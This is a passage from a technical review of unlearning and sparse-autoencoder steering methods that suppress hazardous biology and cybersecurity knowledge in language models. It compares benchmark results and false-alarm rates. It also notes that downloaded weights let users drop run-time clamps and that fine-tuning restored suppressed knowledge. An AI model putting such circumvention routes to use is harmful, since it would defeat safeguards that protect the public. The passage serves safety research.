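For Refusal Clamp, retention on WMDP-Bio is $(0.2718-0.25)/(0.5860-0.25) = 0.065$, and retention on MMLU is $(0.5352-0.25)/(0.5710-0.25) = 0.888$. Alignment is therefore $0.888 \times 0.935 = 0.831$. The paper reports 0.8226, which would fit an original MMLU accuracy of 57.4 per cent rather than the 57.1 per cent it lists.

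| Method | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU, selected subjects (%) | Alignment, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modification | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.8065 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.7964 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.8226 |

Refusal Clamp brought WMDP-Bio accuracy closest to guessing and had the highest Alignment score. But its Alignment score is only 0.016 above RMU's, and about four more wrong answers among the 725 MMLU questions would have erased that lead. The table also shows each method at the settings that scored best on these same questions, which makes small differences even less reliable.

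The two methods differ more in how much they reduce performance on unrelated subjects. RMU lost nothing on MMLU, while Refusal Clamp lost 3.6 points on subjects such as history and geography, which have no connection with bioweapons. This may be because the ten features that trigger it include ones labelled as cybersecurity threats, mental health during the pandemic, and safety rules for public spaces. Khoriaty's group add that their own scores on subjects close to biology may be slightly inflated, because they chose their features by comparison with general biology papers but trained RMU to preserve only Wikipedia text.

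### Gibberish instead of a refusal

As part of a small adversarial test, Khoriaty's group also looked at the models' written output for one randomly chosen WMDP-Bio question, about an assay for viral enzymes. Both the RMU model and the Refusal Clamp model produced gibberish.

One question is weak evidence, but the result fits how the clamp works. Setting the refusal feature to −500 turns it down, so if the feature is labeled correctly, the clamp pushes the model away from refusing. The method is named after the feature it clamps, and nothing in it would make the model decline politely. A clamp that large probably just disrupts the later layers.

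A model that answers in gibberish withholds dangerous information as well as one that refuses. But a student whose question triggers the clamp by mistake gets no explanation and can't tell whether the cause is a safety measure or a broken product. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned to forget a topic were more likely to invent answers, while models instructed through the prompt refused more reliably.

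### Judging a prompt by the share of its tokens

Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which Muhamed and colleagues introduced in April 2025, does judge the whole prompt. The group tested it on gemma-2-2b-it with a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3. The procedure for biology has four steps:

1. Compute each feature's average squared activity on the hazardous papers, $A_F$, and on Wikipedia text, $A_R$. Keep the features in the top 5 per cent by the ratio $A_F/A_R$, and from these take the 20 with the highest $A_F$.
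2. For a prompt $x$, compute $\rho(x)$, the share of tokens on which at least one of the 20 features is active.
3. Compute $\rho$ for the Wikipedia texts as well, and set the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile, so that 5 per cent of these harmless texts lie above it.
4. If $\rho(x) > \tau$, clamp all 20 features to −500 on every token. Otherwise leave the prompt alone.

Squaring in the first step gives more weight to how strongly a feature is active than to how often. A feature with activity 10 on 2 per cent of tokens scores 2.0, while one with activity 1 on half of all tokens scores 0.5. Farrell's ranking, which counted how often a feature was active, would rank the second feature higher.

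Muhamed's group justify squaring the activity with a simplified model in which the output depends linearly on each feature. In that model, the effect of switching a feature off is its average squared activity multiplied by a constant that differs between features. The constant cancels in the ratio $A_F/A_R$, so the ratio correctly compares a feature's influence on the two kinds of text. When the method ranks features by $A_F$ alone, the constant remains, and the group acknowledge that ranking different features by activity may not match ranking them by influence.

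The argument also concerns switching features off, whereas the method clamps them to −500. Clamping a feature with activity $f$ to $-c$ produces a change whose squared size is $(f+c)^2$. With $c = 500$, this is 250,000 for an inactive feature and 260,100 for one with activity 10, a difference of 4 per cent. Once a prompt triggers clamping, the method therefore adds almost the same large vector to every token, whatever the prompt contains.

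As an invented example, suppose that in 950 of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, at most 12 per cent of tokens activate a selected feature, so $\tau = 0.12$. A 30-token question with nine such tokens has $\rho = 0.30$, which triggers the clamp. One with three has $\rho = 0.10$ and does not trigger it, even if those three tokens spell the name of a dangerous pathogen. The first question would also fail to trigger the clamp if it followed 120 tokens of text that activated none of the features, because $\rho$ would fall to 9/150, or 0.06.

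The results below are percentages of the questions that the unmodified model reliably answered. For each method, the group chose the settings that gave the lowest WMDP score while keeping at least 99 per cent of the MMLU answers.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP cybersecurity questions |
|---|---|---|
| No modification | 100 | 100 |
| Farrell's clamp | 59.22 | 52.73 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 88.00 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64 | 26.74 |

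Dynamic SAE Guardrails brought both scores close to guessing. MMLU accuracy stayed at 99.34 per cent in the biology experiment and 99.73 per cent in the cybersecurity one. In the cybersecurity experiment, the model's average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, rose from 7.36 to 7.66. This suggests that ordinary conversation seldom triggered the clamping, but it gives little evidence about what the model writes when features are clamped.

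The gate accounts for much of the improvement over Farrell's clamp. When Muhamed's group removed it and clamped wherever the features fired, clamp values beyond −100 suppressed the hazardous answers but also lowered MMLU accuracy, which had stayed above 99 per cent with the gate. The new way of choosing features also helped on its own. Without a gate, WMDP-Bio accuracy was about 8 per cent lower on average than with Farrell's choice of features at the same clamp strengths.

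### Why RMU's scores differ so much

RMU scores 31.5 per cent on WMDP-Bio in Khoriaty's table and 50 per cent in Muhamed's, although both groups used two-billion-parameter Gemma models. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn. The model scored 29.3 per cent on WMDP-Bio, but its general-knowledge score fell almost to the level of guessing.

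| Experiment | Model | WMDP-Bio questions counted | WMDP-Bio after RMU | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | gemma-2-2b | all 1,273 | 31.5 | 57.1 → 58.3 (selected subjects) |
| Muhamed and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it | 522 reliably known | 50.0 | 100 → at least 99 (known questions) |
| Pan and Wang | Llama-3-8B | all 1,273 | 29.3 | 60.6 → 26.4 |

Much of the gap between the two Gemma results comes from the questions, since the unmodified model scores 58.6 per cent on Khoriaty's set and 100 per cent on Muhamed's. Khoriaty's group define retention as the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps, which partly corrects for this difference. With RMU, retention was 19 per cent in Khoriaty's experiment and $(50-25)/(100-25)$, or 33 per cent, in Muhamed's.

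The remaining difference could come from the model version, the training settings, or Muhamed's use of the questions the model knew best. But RMU suppressed more in Khoriaty's run than in Muhamed's table without losing MMLU accuracy, at least on the base model. Dynamic SAE Guardrails may therefore have beaten RMU partly because Muhamed's RMU run was weak. Its lead over Farrell's clamp is better supported, since the two methods are closely related and the test without the gate helps explain the difference.

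### The optimality theorem

Muhamed's group prove that their threshold is the best possible gate under one assumption. Let $p_F(x)$ and $p_R(x)$ be the probabilities of a prompt $x$ among the texts to forget and the texts to keep. The assumption is that

$$\frac{p_F(x)}{p_R(x)} = g(\rho(x))$$

for some function $g$ that never decreases. The threshold on $\rho$ then catches more hazardous prompts than any other test with the same false-alarm rate, or at least as many.

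The assumption is very strong, since it means that once the share of active tokens is known, nothing else about a prompt helps to tell whether it is hazardous. Suppose two questions of equal length each activate the selected features on nine tokens, but one asks how a vaccine works and the other asks how to make a virus evade it. The theorem requires the two questions to be equally strong evidence of hazard, but a person reading them would disagree. The theorem shows that a threshold is the right way to use $\rho$ if $\rho$ contains all the relevant information, but it doesn't show whether $\rho$ does.

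A second theorem shows that the gate alters fewer harmless prompts than Farrell's clamp and catches just as many hazardous ones, provided that no hazardous prompt has a $\rho$ above zero but at or below the threshold. The proof covers only the number of prompts altered, not how much damage each alteration does. This matters because Farrell's clamp changes only the tokens where a feature is active, while Dynamic SAE Guardrails changes every token.

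### How many harmless prompts would be altered

By design, 5 per cent of the Wikipedia texts used to set the threshold lie above it. Suppose the same share of harmless user prompts exceeded it, and one prompt in 100,000 was hazardous. Among 100,000 prompts, the gate would trigger on about 5,000 harmless ones ($0.05 \times 99{,}999$). Even if it caught every hazardous prompt, 99.98 per cent of its interventions would be mistakes. If one prompt in 1,000 were hazardous, there would still be about 50 mistakes for each correct intervention.

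Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile would cut the 5,000 to about 1,000, but it would let more hazardous prompts through. Muhamed's group found that this happened above the 95th percentile, and that the damage to general knowledge grew below the 90th. They recommend a setting between the two.

The false-alarm rate on user prompts could be well above or below 5 per cent. Muhamed's group measured the distance between the distributions of $\rho$ on Wikipedia and on MMLU questions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and got 0.38. The share of texts above a fixed threshold can't differ between the two datasets by more than this distance, so the false-alarm rate on MMLU could be anywhere from 0 to 43 per cent. At 43 per cent, the gate would alter about 43,000 harmless prompts for each hazardous one.

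On the MMLU questions the group scored, the false-alarm rate was probably closer to 1 per cent. If every false alarm turned a known answer into a guess, a rate of 0.9 per cent would produce the observed accuracy of 99.34 per cent. But those questions excluded biology, where most false alarms should occur. The rate for nurses, biology students and worried parents could be far higher than the average for all users.

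A threshold set on long passages can also misfire much more often on short questions, even when the subject matter is the same. Suppose that each token of harmless text has an independent 5 per cent chance of activating a selected feature. For 500-token passages, the 95th percentile of $\rho$ is then about 6.6 per cent. A harmless 20-token question exceeds this if at least two of its tokens activate a feature, which happens 26 per cent of the time. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Muhamed's group note that the distribution of $\rho$ can depend on length and that false-alarm rates need to be evaluated on new kinds of text.

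Developers could reduce false alarms by setting the threshold on harmless texts that resemble the hazardous ones. Muhamed's experiments on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, give some support for this. The group trained gemma-2-2b-it on the Harry Potter books, then tried to suppress what it had learned, using a fan encyclopedia about the books as the retain set. The model's score on questions about the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. In a similar test that used BBC news articles for both the forget and retain sets, the score on the articles to forget fell from 29.5 to 0.4, and the score on the articles to retain fell from 26.8 to 25.7.

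The gate can therefore separate closely related texts when the retain set is similar to the texts being blocked. For biology, this would mean using general biology papers as the retain set instead of Wikipedia. But particular books or articles, or the invented authors in Hatua's experiments, may be easier to isolate than dangerous virology.

### Does the clamp add anything to the detector?

Once a gate has identified a hazardous prompt, the developer could return a fixed refusal instead of steering the features. Users would get a clear message, so a student who set off the gate by accident would know what had happened. If a refusal works as well as steering, then steering adds little.

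Muhamed's results suggest that the method's effect depends mostly on which prompts the gate catches. If the gate catches a share $q$ of the WMDP-Bio questions, the clamp turns each of these into a guess, and the model still answers the rest correctly, the score is $0.25q + (1-q)$. The observed score of 29.64 per cent then gives $q = 0.94$. This roughly fits the distance of 0.90 that the group measured between Wikipedia and WMDP-Bio, since at that distance a gate that catches 5 per cent of Wikipedia can catch at most 95 per cent of WMDP-Bio. The clamp probably does little more than spoil the answers to the questions that the gate catches, which a refusal would also do.

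Increasing the clamp beyond a modest strength also made little difference. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio had already fallen sharply at a clamp value of −25, and it hardly changed between −100 and −500. Stronger clamping has almost nothing left to suppress, so the score depends on which questions the gate fails to flag.

Virginia Smith, one of Muhamed's co-authors, had helped raise the same objection to unlearning research in general. In 2024, Thaker, Smith and colleagues compared unlearning methods with very simple filters. For WMDP, they had Llama-2-7B judge whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, they instructed the tested model, Zephyr-7B, to give a random wrong answer. An extra check let questions on unrelated subjects through.

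| Method on Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU, all subjects (%) | MMLU, virology (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modification | 63.7 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 56.6 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 |

The filter suppressed much less than RMU but kept most of the model's textbook knowledge of virology. Thaker's group argued that benchmarks that measure only a model's output can't show whether a complicated method does more than a guardrail, though they did not present filters as a complete solution.

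By 2026, detectors had improved. Pan and Wang convert the texts to be blocked into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and group these into clusters. If a new prompt lies close enough to the nearest clusters, a language model reads short descriptions of the blocked topics and decides whether to refuse. On Llama-3-8B, the system refused 96.8 per cent of WMDP-Bio questions and 3.1 per cent of MMLU questions. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 69.7 to 25.6 per cent, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 60.6 per cent. Without the language model's check, the system refused 98.8 per cent of WMDP-Bio questions and 5.0 per cent of MMLU questions.

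These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work on users' questions, which would be new to it. Pan and Wang set the number of clusters as a percentage of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, which indicates that they built the clusters from the same questions they later used for testing. When Pan and Wang simply asked Llama-3-8B whether each question fell within the blocked subject, the model refused only 39.5 per cent of WMDP-Bio questions and wrongly refused 14.5 per cent of MMLU questions.

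Muhamed's gate did far better than that without using the test questions to choose its features, though the hazardous papers it learned from include the ones the questions were based on. SAE features may therefore be useful for detecting hazardous prompts even if clamping them adds little. In one experiment, Muhamed's group chose the features without using any papers, by searching a public catalogue of feature labels for "Biology" and taking the 20 most relevant. They tried a range of thresholds, and the best setting still beat both RMU and Farrell's clamp. The method therefore takes little work to set up, but the result also shows that the benchmark is easy, since a detector for biology in general can do well on it.

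The direction of the push may matter more when the goal is a coherent refusal than when it is to break the answer, which takes only a large push. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, a 2026 paper, combines gates with SAE directions that steer the model towards refusing harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, changing only how the SAE learned its directions improved selective refusal by 20.1 points on one benchmark of harmful requests and 16.8 on another.

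Muhamed's group give several arguments for their method, including that people can read the labels of the selected features and that the whole procedure slows the model by only about 4 to 7 per cent, nearly all of it from running the SAE. Both are good reasons to put the detector inside the model, but the system could just as easily refuse a flagged prompt as clamp features. The group's ablation tests vary the gate, the features and the strength of the clamp, but none replaces the clamp with a refusal.

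The group's best argument for clamping over refusing applies when customers can fine-tune a model through a company's servers. A filter that returns refusals doesn't stop the model from learning during fine-tuning, but a clamp that runs during training can interfere with it. A feature fixed at −500 passes no learning signal back to the earlier layers, so the model has to find another route to the answer. In the group's tests, this delayed the return of the knowledge but didn't prevent it. The clamp could therefore do something a refusal can't for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, but the evidence so far gives little reason to prefer it for companies that only answer prompts.

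## Experiments that train the suppression into the model's weights

Clamping can only protect a model whose weights stay on the company's servers, since anyone who downloads them can leave the clamp out. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2026) calls run-time steering ineffective for open-source releases for this reason, and *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) raises the same objection. Both papers use SAE features to decide what to change in the weights, and the model then runs without the SAE.

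Changing the weights gives a developer less flexibility than clamping a feature. A company that serves its model could switch the clamp off for a vetted vaccine laboratory and leave it on for everyone else, but with changed weights it would need two models. Changing the weights also helps only if the original model was never public, and anyone can still download the originals of the models in these experiments. The change may not be permanent either. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised an RMU-treated model's biology score from 37.4 to 82.0 per cent, close to the 84.5 per cent that the original model scored after the same fine-tuning.

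### How CRISP chooses its features

Ashuach and colleagues released CRISP in August 2025 and published it at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using ready-made SAEs for both.

For biology, they compared 5,000 abstracts on expert-level virology with 5,000 on general biology. Unlike RMU's training on Wikipedia text, CRISP's therefore does separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. For each feature $i$, the method computes two quantities:

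$$\Delta_i = n_i^{\text{virology}} - n_i^{\text{general}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{A_i^{\text{virology}}}{A_i^{\text{general}} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which the feature is active, $A_i$ is its total activity over all tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. CRISP takes the $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_i$ and keeps those whose $\rho_i$ is at least 3.

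These invented figures show why it uses both:

| Feature | Active tokens, virology / general | Total activity, virology / general | Δ | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 60,000 / 6,000 | 180,000 / 15,000 | 54,000 | 12 | kept |
| Scientific prose | 400,000 / 340,000 | 800,000 / 700,000 | 60,000 | 1.1 | fails on ρ |
| One rare virus | 300 / 0 | 1,500 / 0 | 300 | very large | fails on Δ |

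The count removes features that are too rare to matter much on average, and the ratio removes features that are common everywhere. But a developer may want to suppress discussion of a rare virus, and the general virus feature may not be active on it because of feature absorption. The best biology run on Llama started from only the top 10 features per layer, and the best run on Gemma from the top 30.

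### Three losses

CRISP then trains the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction $BA$, making the new matrix $W + BA$. For a square matrix as wide as Gemma-2-2B's activations (2,304 numbers), a rank-8 correction has about 37,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 5.3 million in the full matrix. The developer has to add the correction into $W$ before release, because otherwise a user could leave out the separate correction file as easily as they could remove a clamp.

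Write $a_i(t)$ for the activity of feature $i$ on token $t$, $\bar a(t)$ for the average activity of all features on that token, and $\mathbf{h}(t)$ and $\mathbf{h}'(t)$ for the activations of the original model and the model in training. The three losses are:

$$L_{\text{suppress}} = \underset{\text{virology tokens}}{\text{average}}\Big[\underset{\text{chosen } i}{\text{average}}\; a_i(t) + \lambda\,\bar a(t)\Big]$$

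$$L_{\text{retain}} = \underset{\text{general biology tokens}}{\text{average}} \lVert \mathbf{h}'(t)-\mathbf{h}(t)\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{coherent}} = \underset{\text{20 short texts}}{\text{average}} \lVert \mathbf{h}'(t)-\mathbf{h}(t)\rVert^2 .$$

Training minimises $0.01\,L_{\text{suppress}} + 0.99\,L_{\text{retain}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{coherent}}$. The first term turns down the chosen features on hazardous text, and the second keeps the model's activations on ordinary biology text close to their original values. The third does the same for 20 short, harmless explanations of topics such as vaccines and the immune response, but only at the final layer, so that the model can still write sensibly about topics close to the suppressed subject.

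The term $\lambda\,\bar a(t)$ in CRISP's loss penalises every feature that is active on hazardous text, although Ashuach and colleagues describe the method as changing only the relevant directions. With 30 chosen features, $\lambda = 30$ and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the loss pushes each chosen feature down about 19 times as hard as any other.

SAE feature activations are never negative, so the suppression loss can at most switch a feature off. CRISP therefore trains toward the same result as zero ablation, which Farrell's group found ineffective. It may succeed because it suppresses features at many layers (six in Gemma and thirteen in Llama for the biology runs), leaving later layers less information from which to rebuild the signal. Or training may change the weights in ways that remove more than the chosen features. It is unclear which explanation is right.

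### Results on biology

The group compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, a method that trains the model to treat a dangerous concept as it would a harmless alternative. They tried 200 settings for each method, chose the best setting using half of the questions, and tested it on the other half. This avoids a weakness of Khoriaty's comparison, which used the same questions to choose settings and to test them.

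"Ordinary biology" below means the high-school and college biology parts of MMLU. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and fluency is scored from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.44 | 62.17 | 55.31 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 |
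| Gemma-2-2B, unmodified | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.80 | 40.54 | 35.80 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 |

On Llama, CRISP removed about 86 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy on hazardous questions and kept about 95 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on ordinary biology. RMU removed 78 per cent and kept 83 per cent. On Gemma, RMU suppressed hazardous knowledge slightly more than CRISP but lowered accuracy on ordinary biology by 6.5 points, while CRISP lowered it by less than one.

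Farrell's and Muhamed's groups both left biology out of their side-effect tests, so this result is better evidence than theirs that SAE features can help separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology. But high-school and college biology are still fairly different from the hazardous material. The ordinary-biology score also leaves out MMLU's virology questions, on which RMU lowered scores so much in Li's experiments.

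The CRISP researchers did not compare their method with a clamp. The nearest comparison is Khoriaty's Refusal Clamp on the same base model, Gemma-2-2B. CRISP suppressed slightly less than that clamp but did no measurable damage to general knowledge, whereas the clamp did. However, the two groups used different questions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a fair comparison between clamps and weight changes would need the same target knowledge, retention tests and attempts to recover the suppressed knowledge. No one has run that comparison for hazardous biology.

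### The model still writes about the subject

To measure fluency, Ashuach's group gave each model the openings of 100 sentences on biology, such as one about how antiviral drugs work, and had it write up to 50 more tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the text. A score of 1 means the text is somewhat fluent but has noticeable errors. CRISP lowered Llama's score from 1.24 to 0.77, a loss of 38 per cent, and Gemma's by 14 per cent. RMU and ELM did worse. The same Claude model also wrote the test prompts and the 20 texts in CRISP's coherence loss, which might favour CRISP slightly.

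The grader also scored how strongly the subject appeared in the text, again from 0 to 2. With CRISP, Llama's score fell only from 1.77 to 1.58. The researchers count that as a success because they want the model to discuss harmless virology, but it would not be enough for a developer who wants a model to avoid the subject altogether.

In one published example, the models had to continue a sentence saying that viral replication requires host cells. CRISP's version of Llama continued with sensible text about viral proteins. RMU's version degenerated into short repeated words, while ELM's wrote "I'm not going to talk about that", which is closer to a refusal but unhelpful for such a harmless sentence. These samples cover only ordinary virology. The evidence that CRISP removes hazardous knowledge comes from multiple-choice questions, which don't establish whether the model could still write out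 hazardous details.

### A safer model with a lower score

CRISP's main summary figure is the harmonic mean of five scores:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{5}{\dfrac{1}{100-U}+\dfrac{1}{R}+\dfrac{1}{M}+\dfrac{1}{50F}+\dfrac{1}{50C}},$$

where $U$ is accuracy on hazardous questions, $R$ accuracy on the related harmless subject, $M$ the MMLU score, $F$ fluency and $C$ the presence of the subject.

| Test and model | Unmodified | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
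|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.60 | 33.93 | 52.51 | 60.10 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-2B | 54.37 | 22.13 | 51.91 | 56.70 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.32 | 58.91 | 52.47 | 61.74 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B | 52.57 | 43.33 | 44.79 | 49.02 |

In the last row, all three methods score below the unmodified model. The unmodified Gemma-2-2B answered only 33.90 per cent of the cybersecurity questions correctly, so there was little knowledge to remove. CRISP reduced this to 27.26 per cent, but fluency also fell from 1.05 to 0.81, which lowered the overall score more than the drop in accuracy raised it.

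RMU scores below the unmodified model in every row, which shows how little weight the formula gives to safety. A developer afraid of helping someone build a weapon would give more weight to removing hazardous knowledge and less to fluency. The separate scores are more useful than the average, and in biology CRISP does better than RMU on most of them. In cybersecurity, the best settings of all three methods gave similar trade-offs on Llama, and CRISP and RMU were about equal on Gemma. When the group tried to make the models forget Harry Potter, RMU had the higher overall score on Llama (58.02 to 53.81), and CRISP had the higher one on Gemma.

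### Subspace projection

In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to constrain a version of RMU. They tested the method on gemma-2-2b-it, and only on cybersecurity.

The method begins by ranking SAE features at layer 3 by their activity on hazardous cybersecurity text. The directions of the most relevant features span one subspace, and those of the least relevant span another. RMU drives activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, and subspace projection does the same but picks the vector from the irrelevant subspace:

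$$\mathbf{c} = \gamma\,\frac{P\mathbf{r}}{\lVert P\mathbf{r}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is random, $P$ projects it onto the irrelevant subspace, and $\gamma$ sets the length. A second term holds activations on Wikipedia text in place, as in RMU. A third penalises any part of the weight change that lies outside the relevant subspace. Training can therefore change how the layers handle cybersecurity directions more cheaply than how they handle anything else, though the penalty doesn't forbid other changes.

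The results below are percentages. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Method on gemma-2-2b-it | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modification | 37.59 | 56.83 | 49.20 | 43.75 |
| RMU | 27.13 | 56.00 | 47.12 | 39.80 |
| Steering one feature, strength −200 | 29.94 | 35.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
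| Subspace projection | 23.91 | 55.55 | 48.47 | 42.08 |

Subspace projection did better than RMU on three of the four tests and slightly worse on MMLU. Its 3.22-point advantage on hazardous questions matters little in practice, because RMU's 27 per cent is close to guessing and subspace projection's 24 per cent is just below it. The 2.28-point advantage in mathematics is more useful to a developer.

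Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that changing the weights does less damage than a well-designed clamp. The run-time steering that did so badly in the table used a single feature with no gate. Muhamed's gated clamp suppressed cybersecurity answers on the same model with almost no loss on MMLU.

The mechanism is also in some doubt. The paper describes the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal (at right angles) to every relevant direction, but the procedure builds the two subspaces separately and does nothing to make them orthogonal. The group used 1,024 features to build them. If each subspace had 1,024 dimensions and a random orientation, a vector in one would have on average 44 per cent of its squared length in the other ($1{,}024/2{,}304$). The target vector may therefore still point partly along cybersecurity directions. This may do little harm, since RMU works with an entirely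 random direction, but it weakens the claim that the method moves representations of hazardous text into an unrelated subspace.

### Training the dictionary instead of the model

CRISP and subspace projection both use SAEs that other researchers trained for general purposes. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) argue that such SAEs are poorly suited to narrow targets, and train one specially. Their method, SCALPEL, subtracts features while the model runs and does not change its weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the subtraction, as they can with clamping. But better features might also improve methods that change the weights, and the researchers name this as the natural next step.

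Their argument starts from the reconstruction error. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, and concept $j$ contributes an average squared length $E_j$, then under simplifying assumptions

$$\text{reconstruction error} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j),$$

where $C_j$ is the share of concept $j$ that the SAE captures. Suppose that general English prose has $E = 1{,}000$ and one author's biography has $E = 3$. Capturing one more per cent of the prose reduces the error by 10, while capturing the whole biography reduces it by only 3. Training then favours the prose. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the three main directions of background variation carried 329 times as much variance as the three main directions left in the target authors' texts after removing the background.

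SCALPEL adds to the training a contrastive loss that rewards the SAE for giving similar features to different texts about the same author and different features to background texts. The group made the author texts by rewording facts about invented authors from TOFU, the benchmark that Hatua's group used. They split the features into a common block and an author-specific block, and steer only features from the second. To suppress an author, they subtract a multiple of each selected feature's contribution wherever that feature is active.

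They compared methods by a margin: the average probability of the right answer on authors to keep, minus its probability on authors to forget. The best margins in their search over settings were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE, one block | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
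| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

Contrastive training brought steering from far behind RMU to about level with it. The second block did not change the margin, even though it made the features look much more specific. With a standard SAE on Qwen, the five best features per author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background. This ratio rose to 4.0 with one block and 24.5 with two. Beyond a certain point, making features more specific may not improve suppression.

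Zehavi and colleagues have not completed their evaluation on WMDP-Bio. Their theory predicts a smaller advantage when the target already makes up a large part of the model's activations. This may be true of virology as a whole, which is much broader than one invented author. The advantage might be larger for a single laboratory method.

### What remains of interpretability

With a clamp, a developer can record which features triggered it on a given prompt and stop clamping any feature that causes problems. CRISP allows neither after training. The feature labels describe what the developer trained the model to suppress, but the training makes small changes to many weights, and those changes have no labels. To restore one feature, the developer would have to train the model again.

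The labels are still useful for checking, before training, which features were selected. The ten leading features that CRISP selected at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B include ones labelled as viral infections and the Covid-19 pandemic, but also one for vaccines and immunisation. Five others have labels with no obvious connection to disease: flowers, financial crises, economic inequality, ongoing commitments, and technical codes. Ashuach and colleagues found that the "flowers" feature is also active on text about viral replication, and the "financial crises" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. The labels may be incomplete, or the features may mix several subjects. In either case, someone who relied on the labels would misjudge what the training suppresses.

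It is also hard to tell what the training has done to the knowledge. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is gone. CRISP might make this problem worse, because it rewards the model for activations in which an SAE trained on the original model no longer detects virology. The model could earn that reward by representing virology in a form that this SAE can't detect.

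A successful intervention also does not prove that the researchers have found the mechanism the model normally uses. The survey describes a case in which the edited direction combined a part that tracked the concept without affecting the answer and a part that could affect the answer but was normally inactive. Editing the direction connected the two, which changed the answer through a route the model had not been using.

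PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh's group, keeps more of the change traceable by editing selected weights directly instead of training them. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, whose output is a weighted sum $\sum_j m_j \mathbf{v}_j$. The vectors $\mathbf{v}_j$ are stored in the weights, and the input determines the coefficients $m_j$. PISCES passes each $\mathbf{v}_j$ through an SAE, finds the vectors that strongly contain a chosen feature, rebuilds them with that feature set to a negative value, and writes them back into the model. A developer can then list which vectors changed and which feature caused each change.

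The group tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter and guns, using questions that called for written answers instead of multiple choice. Accuracy on questions about the concept fell to 7.7 per cent of its original level in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 14.3 per cent in gemma-2-2b-it. Accuracy on similar subjects stayed at 87.6 per cent of the original for Llama and 84.1 per cent for Gemma. RMU did almost as well on Llama, with 8.3 and 86.7 per cent, but clearly worse on Gemma, with 21.8 and 77.2 per cent.

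PISCES depends heavily on the quality of the features. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, the edit reduced accuracy on questions about a concept further when the chosen features matched that concept more closely (a correlation of −0.72 between match and accuracy), and the model lost more general knowledge when the edit used more features. PISCES worked best on subjects such as golf and baseball, for which the SAE had clear features, and less well on uranium, for which the SAE lacked them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test PISCES on WMDP.

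## Experiments that steer refusal and topics in open-ended conversation

To find out what a steered model does in conversation, researchers have to let it write freely and judge its replies. Studies that do this turn down features for a topic, as Farrell's group did with biology, or turn up features that are active when the model refuses. None of them concentrates on bioweapons, but together they measure refusals, over-refusal and writing quality, which multiple-choice tests leave out.

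### Raising a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

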